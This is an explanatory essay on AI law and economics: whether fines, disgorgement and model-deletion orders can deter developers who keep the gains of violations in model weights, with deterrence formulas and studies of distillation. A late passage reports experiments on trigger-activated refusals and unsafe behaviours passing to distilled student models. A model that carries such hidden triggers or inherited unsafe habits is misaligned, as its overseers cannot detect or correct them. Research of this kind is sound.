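# Can Liability Deter AI Developers Who Keep the Gain in Their Model Weights?

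## What does a developer keep after a violation, and what can the law do about it?

Liability is the legal duty to answer for a wrong, usually by paying money. Courts and regulators use it to repair harm and to deter it, because a company that expects to pay for breaking a rule has a reason to follow the rule. Deterrence is easiest when a violation leaves the company with nothing of value, or when a court can take away whatever it leaves. A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) who breaks the law while building a model still has the model afterwards. The model is a computer file that is easy to copy, and it works as well after the developer has paid the penalty as it did before.

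### What training leaves behind

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function whose general structure engineers write in code. It also has a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine the model's output for any input. Developers find the weights by training the model rather than choosing them by hand.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains training with a toy model that predicts a company's sales from its advertising budget. The model multiplies the budget by one number and adds another, and these two numbers are its weights. The weights start as guesses, say 2 and 5,000, and the predictions are no better than chance. The training procedure compares the predictions with the company's past records and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, for example to 50 and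 7,500. If the company then shreds its sales records, the weights stay the same, and the model predicts next year's sales as well as before.

A language model works on the same principle with billions of weights. The Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow, and training adjusts the weights to make "people" slightly more likely. Training repeats this for each later word in the passage, and then for an enormous number of other passages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the model for particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch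 costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

That money mainly buys the weights. In *The Deletion Remedy*, the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) describes them as the primary asset that training produces, because anyone who holds them can largely reproduce the model's abilities without training it again. Developers therefore guard them. The Copyright Office notes that Meta lets anyone read the code for the structure of one of its Llama models, but requires people to accept a licence before they download the weights.

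Deleting the training data does very little to a finished model, because its training is already over. Deletion does prevent the developer from using that data to train its next model, which Wilf-Townsend counts as a real penalty. But he adds that the penalty shrinks if the developer keeps its existing models, since those can help train new ones.

Google and publishers disagree about whether the weights also hold copies of the training data. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and publishers replied with examples of models producing near-verbatim passages. Both have a point, since a model may learn general patterns from some texts and the exact wording of others. One study that the Office discusses found that a language model had memorised at least one percent of a dataset of more than 200 million documents. The answer matters a good deal in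 copyright law, where a file that contains copies may itself infringe. It matters less for deterrence, because the model's general abilities remain in the weights either way.

Deletion does not undo the legal wrong either. According to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Copyright Office's position is that discarding the data after training does not change the infringement analysis. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the developer to a thief who returns the goods: the return may soften the punishment, but the theft still happened. Their argument assumes that training on copyrighted work without permission is infringement. Developers dispute this, arguing that such training is fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying. If a court agrees, there is no violation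 to penalise.

Utsunomiya and colleagues identify two benefits of a violation that outlast the deletion of the data. The developer has avoided the cost of getting the data lawfully, and it has a head start because it finished the model sooner than a law-abiding rival could have. One can add whatever the developer builds next, since it can train the same weights further or use the model's outputs to train another model (distillation). The retained gain is the part of these benefits that the developer still has after paying every penalty and obeying every order.

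The retained gain is the difference between the developer's position after the violation and the position it would have reached lawfully. This is rarely the value of the whole model. If a few thousand unlawful documents sat among hundreds of millions of lawful ones, the gain may be close to zero. The gain equals the model's full value if the model could not have existed without the violation.

### Two kinds of violation

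An AI developer can break the law through what it puts into a model or through how it builds and releases one.

An unlawful input is material the developer had no right to take or train on. Everalbum, a photo storage company, trained a face recognition algorithm on its customers' pictures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the company misled customers about their control over this use and kept photos that customers believed had been deleted when they deactivated their accounts.

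Unlawful conduct is a breach of a rule about how a developer must build, test, secure or release a model, and it can occur even if all the training data was lawful. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws). The statute defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A developer's plan might promise certain safeguards for any model that can give expert-level help with biological weapons. If the developer finds that its new model can give such help, but releases it without the safeguards because a competitor is about to launch, it violates the statute on the day of release, even if nobody ever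 misuses the model.

The gain depends on the violation. With an unlawful input, some of the weights' value comes from material that belonged to other people, and a court can at least try to estimate how much. In the California example, the weights may be identical to the ones a careful developer would have produced, but the developer gained time in the market and saved the money it would have spent on safeguards. If a rule prohibited the capability altogether, the gain would be the capability itself.

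Everalbum also had victims, its customers, who could in principle have sued. An unsafe release may have no victims for years, or ever, and until it does, a court has no losses to compensate.

### The remedies

Compensatory damages are the ordinary remedy in a private lawsuit. The court estimates what the victim lost and orders the wrongdoer to pay that sum.

Statutory damages let victims recover money without proving a loss. The legislature sets an amount or a range, and the court applies it. This helps most when losses are real but hard to value in dollars. Privacy is the standard example. Wilf-Townsend observes that courts often hesitate to put any dollar value on a loss of privacy, so a company can be liable and still owe no compensation.

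Punitive damages come on top of compensation. Courts award them for especially blameworthy conduct, in order to punish it and to discourage others.

A fine, or civil penalty, goes to the state rather than the victim. California's Attorney General enforces civil penalties for breaches of SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

Disgorgement is a gain-based penalty that makes wrongdoers give up the profit their wrong caused, while compensatory damages are based on harm. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money. The Court relied on what it called "traditional equitable principles" (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement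 for SEC Disgorgement*). Equity, the old body of law under which judges order people to act or to hand things over, extends well beyond securities, so the Court's reasoning may influence AI cases even though the ruling itself concerns only the SEC.

An earlier Supreme Court decision limited disgorgement to net profits, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, and Morgan Lewis' *A Unanimous Supreme Court Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers* (2026) notes that courts may not use it as punishment. At most, then, disgorgement puts the wrongdoer back where it started. It may not do even that to an AI developer that spends more than it earns, because such a company can have no net profit to surrender and still own very valuable weights.

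An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A court might order a developer to stop selling a product, to delete a dataset or to change how it collects data.

Model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, is an injunction to destroy the model. The FTC first ordered it in 2019, against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica. Wilf-Townsend warns that the name "disgorgement" is misleading. Disgorgement must be proportionate to the unjust gain, and that gain must come from the wrong, but the FTC's usual wording covers any model developed "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data, however little that data contributed. The remedy began in data cases, and Frazier and Lee (2026) describe in a podcast discussion of its history how it has since come to be considered for a much broader range of AI harms.

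Of these remedies, only an injunction can directly affect the weights. Money remedies leave the developer in possession of them, so they can deter only by their size. Wilf-Townsend accepts that this could work in principle, since a fine could be so large that a company would rather delete its model than pay. But he sees no particular reason to think that damages under any existing law come near that level. A larger fine also wouldn't obviously solve a second problem. If using the model is not a new violation, a developer that has paid for the original one has every reason to keep using the model.

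### Deterrence, compensation and timing

A remedy compensates the victim if it leaves them no worse off, and it deters the developer if the prospect of it leads them to decide against the violation. A remedy can achieve one of these aims and fail completely at the other.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a publisher's archive. A licence would cost $2 million, but negotiating it would delay the model by a year, and launching a year earlier is worth $40 million. The developer copies the archive without asking, and a court later awards the publisher $2 million, the full price of the licence. The award fully compensates the publisher but leaves the developer $40 million better off than if it had obeyed the law, so it won't deter the next developer in the same position.

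Some people would defend that result because the publisher got its price, the public got the model sooner, and on paper nobody lost. Contract lawyers call this reasoning efficient breach. Utsunomiya and colleagues reject it for training data, arguing that it makes misappropriation rational whenever the expected penalty is below the cost of a licence. The disagreement is about whether the law is setting a price for the conduct or forbidding it, and whether the award covers all the harm. Both points are arguable for copied articles, but the defence is much weaker for a release that could contribute to mass deaths, because no payment can compensate the people killed.

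Damages, fines, disgorgement and deletion orders are ex post penalties, which come after a violation or a harm, often years later. The law can also act earlier through ex ante rules, which a developer must satisfy before it trains, uses or releases a model, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. SB 53 contains several. For example, it requires covered developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day they deploy it.

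Ex ante rules and ex post liability can overlap. If the only consequence of ignoring an ex ante rule is a fine two years later, the developer faces the same calculation as under liability, with the model already built and earning money. The rule avoids this problem only if someone can stop the training or the release. Utsunomiya and colleagues want the industry to move toward having developers prove where their data came from before training begins.

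A developer is deciding today whether to break a rule. Breaking it will add something to the model weights or deliver them sooner, and the developer will be able to use them before and after any penalty. The penalty may come late, be small, or never come if nobody discovers the violation. If the benefit stays in the weights, can an ex post penalty make the violation not worth committing?

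## How large must a penalty be if the gain cannot be taken back?

Utsunomiya and colleagues think no such penalty is enough as long as the developer keeps the model. They call the problem moral hazard, an economist's term for the carelessness of people who don't bear the full consequences of their actions. If the law only requires a company to delete its unlawful data, the company keeps the model and has, in their words, "laundered the benefit of the violation into a permanent commercial asset". They conclude that a remedy has to apply to the model itself.

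The argument succeeds against a remedy of data deletion alone, because deletion takes too little from a company to deter it, even if regulators caught every violator. But Utsunomiya and colleagues extend the argument to any company that keeps the main benefit after paying a "manageable penalty", and that conclusion depends on what counts as manageable. A burglar who has spent the money cannot give it back either, but a heavy enough fine can still deter the burglary, because deterrence depends on whether the burglar expects to end up worse off overall, whatever form the loss takes.

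### The deterrence condition

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect it to benefit them more than other uses of the same time and money. Increasing either the probability of conviction or the punishment makes the offence less attractive.

The arithmetic is simplest for a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of a person with a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000. If risk neutral, this person treats that risk the same as definitely having to pay $10,000, so an offence that brings in less than $10,000 is not worth committing.

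An AI developer's case has two complications. The penalty may arrive years after the gain, and a court may be able to take back part of the gain itself. With both added, Becker's approach needs five quantities:

- G is the gain from the violation over the lawful alternative, valued on the day the developer decides.
- p is the probability that the developer ever has to pay a penalty.
- d is the discount for delay, or what a dollar payable at judgment costs the developer today.
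- F is the fine, including any damages or other money the developer must pay on top of giving up the gain.
- R is the part of the gain that a court can still remove at judgment, valued on that day.

The violation does not pay if

p × d × (F + R) ≥ G

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by breaking a rule. It expects a 30% chance of a penalty, which it would pay four years from now. If it discounts future money at 15% a year, a dollar due in four years costs it about 57 cents today. Multiplying by the 30% chance reduces the expected cost of each dollar of fine to about 17 cents, so the fine must be about $11.7 billion to outweigh the $2 billion gain. This assumes the court can remove none of the gain. If the court could remove $1 billion of it, the necessary fine would be about $10.7 billion.

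The fine changes a great deal with the odds and the delay. This table gives the fine, in billions of dollars, that would deter the same $2 billion violation when the developer keeps the whole gain:

| Chance of a penalty | Paid at once | Paid after 4 years | Paid after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 60% | 3.3 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| 30% | 6.7 | 11.7 | 20.4 |
| 10% | 20.0 | 35.0 | 61.2 |

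So fines can still deter a developer that keeps its gain, if they can rise far enough. Each dollar of gain that a court cannot remove adds one dollar to the necessary fine. A low probability of a penalty and a long delay weaken deterrence much more, because they reduce the effect of every dollar of the penalty. In the example, removing $1 billion of the gain reduces the necessary fine by $1 billion, while doubling the chance of a penalty reduces it by almost $6 billion. A regulator with a limited budget might do better to hire investigators than to work out how to extract a dataset's value from a trained model.

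The condition also shows that Utsunomiya and colleagues set too low a threshold for deterrence when they compare the expected penalty with the licence fee. Misappropriation can still be rational when the expected penalty is well above that fee, because the developer also gains time. In the earlier example of the publisher's archive, the head start was worth $40 million, so an expected penalty of $10 million, five times the licence fee, would not deter the developer.

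Taking back only the gain (disgorgement), on the other hand, does not deter. If the developer's $2 billion grows at 15% a year, it becomes $3.5 billion by the fourth year. Even if a court could value that gain perfectly and took all of it, without a fine the developer would only be back where it started, and it would keep everything if it wasn't caught. With a 30% chance of being caught, the expected loss is worth $0.6 billion on the day the developer decides whether to commit the violation, so the violation is still worth $1.4 billion on average. It remains profitable on average at any probability of being caught below 100%. Since American courts may not use disgorgement as punishment, it can deter only in combination with some other penalty.

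An order to destroy a whole model is different because the developer may lose more than it gained from the violation. If most of the model's value came from lawful work, losing that part of the value acts like a fine and should be counted under F in the condition.

Becker pointed out that raising fines costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting them, because the money only changes hands, whereas raising the probability of conviction requires more police and judges. If offenders were risk neutral, the cheapest policy would be to convict very few of them and fine those few enormous sums. If offenders enjoy risk, however, a higher chance of conviction deters them more than an equal percentage increase in the punishment. Becker cites studies of seven felonies that found this pattern. It may not apply to AI companies, and a cautious one might respond to a smaller fine than the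 formula requires. But a start-up whose backers are betting on an enormous payoff may be closer to Becker's risk-lovers. A 60% chance of paying $5.8 billion would deter such a company more than a 30% chance of paying $11.7 billion, although the two cost about the same on average.

### Should the penalty follow the harm or the gain?

A legislature cannot know the gain, G, from every future violation, so it needs a rule for setting the penalty. It can base the penalty on the victims' loss or on the violator's gain. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue for basing it on harm, although a gain-based penalty seems the natural choice for a developer that keeps its gain.

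Polinsky and Shavell favor harm-based penalties because courts make mistakes. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping a safety test, and the release then causes $100 million of damage. If the court measures both figures correctly and always catches the developer, a penalty based on either one deters it, as long as the court adds a small amount to the gain. But if the court estimates the saving at $9 million, a gain-based penalty lets the developer keep $1 million. It therefore skips the test, and other people suffer $100 million of damage because of a $1 million error. Under a harm-based penalty, the court could underestimate the damage by $80 million and the developer would still lose money by skipping the test. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a court estimates a $1,000 gain at $950, so a gain-based penalty leaves the wrongdoer with a $50 profit whether the harm is $2,000 or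 $200,000.

Polinsky and Shavell also calculate how much court errors reduce social welfare in a population of a million people, each of whom can commit a harmful act. The gain and the harm vary independently from $1 to $100, and a person who commits an act that the court judges more harmful than beneficial has to pay. Social welfare is the total gain minus the total harm from the acts people choose to commit, and it is $16.665 million if courts make no errors. If courts can be wrong by up to $1 about either figure, and people know in advance which way the court will err, welfare drops by 32% under gain-based penalties and by less than 1% under harm-based ones. Even if courts can be wrong by up to $25 about the harm and only $1 about the gain, welfare drops by 35% under gain-based penalties and by 4% under harm-based ones. Polinsky and Shavell find that harm is still the better basis if people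 cannot predict the errors.

A harm-based penalty can still deter a developer that might escape it. In the skipped-test example, with the 30% probability and four-year delay applied, a $100 million penalty counts as about $17 million in the developer's decision, which is still more than the $10 million it would save. A $9 million penalty counts as about $1.5 million. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point with an act that brings in $100 and has an even chance of causing $500 of harm. If the law penalizes the act only when harm occurs, a gain-based penalty costs $50 on average and fails to deter, while a harm-based one costs $250 and succeeds.

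All this depends on the harm being much larger than the gain. When a developer copies training data, the harm may well be smaller than the gain, as it was with the publisher's archive. A penalty based on harm would not stop that copying. By Polinsky and Shavell's standard it should not, because they count an act as undesirable only if the victim loses more than the wrongdoer gains. Anyone who thinks a developer should have to get permission before copying will reject that standard.

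There is also an economic objection. The $40 million head start may benefit only the developer. If launching early is valuable mainly because it wins customers from a rival that stopped to negotiate licences, the rival's loss offsets much of the gain. Becker argues similarly that theft is more than a transfer from victim to thief, because thieves in a competitive trade use up time and equipment worth roughly as much as they steal, and society gets nothing for that effort. Developers racing to exploit a forbidden shortcut could waste resources in the same way.

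Where the gain has no social value, the law has no reason to let anyone buy the right to it, and a penalty based on the gain makes more sense. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge in *Punitive Damages* that courts may need punitive damages to deprive people of "socially illicit gains" from malicious acts. Cooter proposes in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* that courts should typically impose the minimum punishment needed to deter wrongdoing. To find that minimum, a court must know roughly what the wrongdoer stood to gain.

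Gain is also the better starting point when nobody can quantify the harm. Gilboa, Kaplan and Sarel (2024) make this case for climate change, where most of the harm lies in the future and has complicated causes, while the profits are immediate and very large. They would pursue the profits through the law of unjust enrichment, which concerns benefits that a person has no right to keep. Hebrew University's *Climate Change as Unjust Enrichment* describes the approach as useful where defendants have clearly broken environmental rules but the damage is hard to quantify. Gilboa, Kaplan and Sarel's later chapter, *Unjust Enrichment and Climate Litigation* (2025), adds that focusing on present profits avoids difficulties in proving causation.

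An unsafe release can raise the same difficulty, because a harm-based penalty would be zero until a disaster and too large to pay afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. But the developer's saving exists from the first day, and some of it appears in the company's accounts. In a note, Polinsky and Shavell cite a useful precedent from American environmental law, a penalty at least equal to the economic value of the delay in complying. A regulator could apply that idea to a developer that released a model six months before its safeguards were ready.

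Courts may struggle to measure an AI developer's gain accurately. They can easily establish what a skipped safety test would have cost, but the value of a six-month lead is harder to determine because it depends on what rivals would have done. Counting documents is also an unreliable way to measure the gain from unlawful training data. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite research finding that a model's performance depends disproportionately on a small set of high-quality material, such as professional journalism and edited books. If 1% of the training data was unlawful, it may have contributed far more than 1% of the model's value. A court that went by the percentage would then set the penalty too low, which is the mistake Polinsky and Shavell worry about.

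To address this, they suggest charging the gain plus a margin large enough to cover a likely underestimate. This could be better than charging the full harm, because smaller penalties cost less to impose. They note that a racketeering statute already allows fines of up to twice a defendant's gross profits.

A margin for measurement error, however, will not usually cover the chance of escape. A penalty of twice the gain is enough only if each dollar of penalty counts for at least 50 cents in the developer's decision, and in the worked example it counts for 17 cents. The usual answer is to divide the penalty by the probability of punishment. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) calls this the multiplier principle and gives the example of a violation with a one-in-four chance of punishment, which calls for a penalty of four times the harm. Craswell warns that the right amount is lower under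 some ways of setting penalties. But some correction is necessary if violators often escape, and Polinsky and Shavell regard a significant chance of escape as the ordinary justification for punitive damages.

A well-known multiplier in American law lets victims of antitrust violations recover three times their damages (statute quoted in Sidak 2026, *Antitrust Treble Damages and Economic Efficiency*). Applied to the developer in the worked example, the same rule would deter the violation only if the victims had lost at least $3.9 billion, almost twice what the developer gained. A penalty based on the developer's gain would need a multiplier of nearly six.

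Multipliers of that size can deter lawful training where the law is unclear. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 90% chance of winning in court on fair use. The risk of an $11.7 billion fine four years from now would still be equivalent to a cost of almost $670 million today. If the training were worth less than that, the developer would give it up, even though it was probably lawful. A very large fine is easier to defend for breach of a specific rule, such as a published commitment to install a safeguard before release, because the developer can know beforehand whether it is complying.

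### When keeping the gain becomes decisive

The conclusion that a larger fine can make up for a retained gain assumes that the fine can grow without limit, but statutes often cap fines. Suppose the cap is $1 billion, the violation is again worth $2 billion, and regulators are effective enough to make the chance of a penalty 80%. If the developer keeps the gain, the expected penalty is worth less than $0.5 billion at the time of the decision, so the violation is very profitable. If the court can also remove the whole gain, which has grown to $3.5 billion by the time of the judgment, the expected penalty rises to just over $2 billion and the violation is no longer profitable. In this case, Utsunomiya and colleagues are right that the remedy has to remove the gain. Enforcement must also be likely, because at a 30% chance of a penalty, the expected penalty would be worth less than $0.8 billion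 even with the capped fine and full removal combined.

A company's assets also limit what it can pay, whatever the statute allows. A penalty of $11.7 billion is a real threat only if the developer has $11.7 billion when the judgment arrives. A large technology company with other businesses may have it. A start-up whose entire value came from the violation does not, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof. A court can take at most the gain itself, so the start-up is in the same position as under perfect disgorgement. Any chance of escaping liability makes the violation worthwhile, and a higher statutory fine doesn't change that.

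Delay can also weaken deterrence, even without a cap. If the developer discounts the future at 15% a year, as the table assumes, waiting eight years for payment instead of four raises the necessary fine from $11.7 billion to $20.4 billion. A developer that doubts it will survive that long may use a much higher discount rate. At 50% a year, even the four-year fine would have to be about $34 billion. A court can add interest, but this cancels the effect of delay only if the interest rate is as high as the developer's discount rate.

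A developer that expects to fail unless it wins the race is the hardest to deter, because it gains more by breaking a rule to win. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion to a developer that launches first and $18 billion to one that launches second. Breaking a rule to launch first gains the developer $2 billion, as before. If launching second would bankrupt it, the same violation gains it $20 billion, and the fine needed to deter it rises to about $117 billion, which it could not pay even if it won.

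Some developers may see their situation roughly this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that for many AI companies, falling behind competitors is the most salient threat to survival, because liability for a catastrophe is by definition rare and uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says, more cautiously, that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against faster ones.

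There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave under this kind of pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. Unsafe choices also added to the player's risk of a setback. The setback could affect only players who won or tied, so it worked rather like a penalty on successful violators. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

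Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more often than those ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analysis of race position in advance, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. A short game is also a poor model of a company with lawyers and a board. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that developers in a close race would respond to a higher expected penalty as smoothly as the formula implies.

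Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme version of the race mathematically. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks, and the loser gets nothing. A failed deployment would be a catastrophe for both players, no matter which one caused it. Tan shows that fear of this shared loss deters neither player, however large the loss is, because each bears the same risk whether it deploys first or lets the rival do so.

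Liability that falls only on the player who deploys does not drop out. If deployment costs I and goes safely with probability s, and the deploying player must pay L if it goes wrong, that player will deploy first once the prize is worth at least

(I + (1 − s) × L) / s

With a cost of $10 billion and an 80% chance of safety, a player who faces no liability deploys for any prize above $12.5 billion. A liability of $100 billion raises that threshold to $37.5 billion, so even a partial penalty prevents some dangerous deployments. Tan calculates that the liability would have to equal both players' combined losses to make them as cautious as society would want, but concedes that nobody could put up such a sum for a global catastrophe.

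Tan would require developers to put up the money in advance, so that delay or inability to pay could not weaken the threat. A developer would forfeit the money for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. But a developer that values victory at $500 billion will still deploy, and Tan accepts that forfeiting the money can be "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance".

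That result depends heavily on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. Several companies sell leading AI models today, so second place is worth something. In Tan's model, if the loser received a quarter of the prize, the threshold with the same $100 billion liability would double to $75 billion, because a player would lose less by letting the other go first.

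## How permanent is the gain?

The calculations so far treated the gain from a violation as a sum of money that the developer keeps and invests. A real gain consists of the weights, the models and training data the developer makes with them, what its staff learned, and the customers and investors it won by being early. A court could take some of these away. Others lose most of their value within a year or two even if no court acts.

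### How quickly weights lose value

The weights are the easiest part of the gain to remove, because a court can order the developer to delete them. They don't wear out, but they lose value quickly, because customers pay for a model that is better than the alternatives and the alternatives keep improving.

Some of those alternatives are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how soon they catch up with closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. For each major open-weight release, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.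 Other well-known open models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind when they came out.

Three months is probably a low estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because a developer can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose. Raschka adds that developers of closed models may have reached their scores earlier with unreleased models.

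Even ten months is short compared with the years a lawsuit can take. An open model can also reduce a leading model's earnings before fully catching up with it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and that Kimi costs half as much to use.

Developers also make their own models obsolete. According to Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within six months. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, about two years after releasing it.

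Open models limit what a deletion order can take away. A developer that had to delete its model could download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day and resume work perhaps three to ten months behind the leaders. Open models also limit the gain from breaking the law, because a law-abiding developer could have started from one too. If a company was never near the front, breaking the law might give it very little that it couldn't soon have downloaded.

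### How abilities pass to a new model

A developer can avoid this loss of value by using the weights to build a better model before they become obsolete, either by training them further or by distilling them into new weights.

To continue training, the developer copies the weights and trains the copy on new material. The copy starts with everything the old model had learned, and much of that remains after the new training.

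A descendant model that seems to lack an ability may still hold most of what it needs to regain it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model, on both Korean and English text, until the two produced almost the same outputs. When they trained both models on some Korean, the formerly bilingual one recovered the language much faster than the other learned it.

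Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Copying the weights had therefore preserved the hidden ability, while imitating the outputs of a model without Korean did not make Korean easier to learn. These models were tiny by current standards, but the difference matters for unlearning, the attempt to remove an ability from a trained model.

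Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the outputs of an old one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers many prompts, and the student trains on the answers as if they were ordinary text. A rival needs only a customer account to do this. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can copy more thoroughly, because it can see the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word at every point in a text. It can then adjust the student until its probabilities are similar.

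Developers already make leading models this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding and distilling more than ten of them into one. The combined model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists. If the specialists started as copies of the same model, the developer may not need this training. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the combined weights directly, after running each specialist on a few hundred of its own answers.

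Suppose a developer trains one of twelve specialist models on stolen medical records. The final model can acquire that specialist's skill without processing any of the records, and would keep it even if the developer later deleted both the records and the specialist. The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording could arguably cover the final model too, but someone would first have to discover its connection to the stolen records.

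### What the student inherits

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether knowledge can pass between models through unrelated text. They trained teacher models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The teachers then wrote either answers to general prompts or sequences of numbers, and four student models were trained on this text. The students' average GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.1% with the general answers and to 29.4% with the numbers.

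These effects are small, since guessing would score about 25%. Mansurov and colleagues also repeated the test on one student with a teacher that had not studied GPQA. That teacher's numbers raised the student's score by 2 points, more than half the 3.5-point gain from the GPQA teacher's numbers. The evidence from the general answers is stronger, because the ordinary teacher's answers did not improve the score, while the GPQA teacher's raised it by 5 points.

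A narrower behavior barely transferred through written text. Mansurov and colleagues trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger, and the teachers refused at least 99% of such requests. Student models trained on the teachers' writing refused at most 3%. When the students instead learned to match the teachers' full probabilities on general prompts, they refused 57.5% on average. This is probably because broad knowledge slightly changes much of what a model writes, while a response to a rare trigger has little effect on the writing until the trigger appears. A developer distilling its own model has access to the full probabilities, so it can transfer more than a rival who sees only the answers.

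Unsafe habits can also pass to a student, though not reliably. In one setting of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), distillation on filtered data raised unsafe behaviour by 34 percentage points, with large differences between training runs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences written by a teacher with a preference for wolves. Under one training setting, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50%. The share was only 13% when the test left out the standard introduction used in training, and the effect disappeared when training could change all of the student's weights.

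Distillation is less likely to preserve exact copies of training text than general abilities. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a large teacher on a million passages from the web. They trained a smaller student to match the teacher's probabilities on those passages, and a second small model on the same passages in the ordinary way. They gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinarily trained small model had not, and the student reproduced only 18 of them.

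Borkar and colleagues report that the student still recovered 78% of the teacher's advantage in predicting new text, but their figures support this for only two of the three model families they tested. In the third, which was the source of the 1,955 passages, the student recovered less than 20%.

Distillation doesn't always remove the copies either. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that a student model distilled from a larger one memorised 3.70% of its training data, compared with 3.72% under direct training. A publisher might therefore still find its own words in a distilled model, but this isn't guaranteed.

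Copied work becomes harder to trace each time a new model is trained on an earlier model's outputs. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a developer that filters obvious copies out of a model's outputs, trains a second model on what remains, and uses that model to produce data for a third. The author of a copied novel may then find nothing in the third model to compare with the book, and the developer's own records may be the only proof of where the model came from.

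The datasets in such a chain, usually called synthetic data, are another part of the gain. A court that knows they exist can order the developer to delete them as easily as it can order the deletion of the weights. They probably also lose value with age, since a newer model can usually generate better training material. But once a developer has trained a successor model on them, deleting them achieves as little as deleting the original data did.

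### Does a lead grow or shrink?

If each model helps to build the next, a developer that gets ahead by breaking the law might stay ahead. DeepSeek, for example, used its specialist models to build their successor. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes using the model under training to grade answers on tasks that have no simple test of correctness, so human graders were needed for only a small number of examples.

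Customers can strengthen the effect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead in some areas by training directly on user feedback, and that real revenue attracts more investment. A court could order a developer to delete the feedback, but it could not easily undo the investment, which falls outside disgorgement because it isn't profit. The court would also have no obvious reason to send satisfied customers elsewhere.

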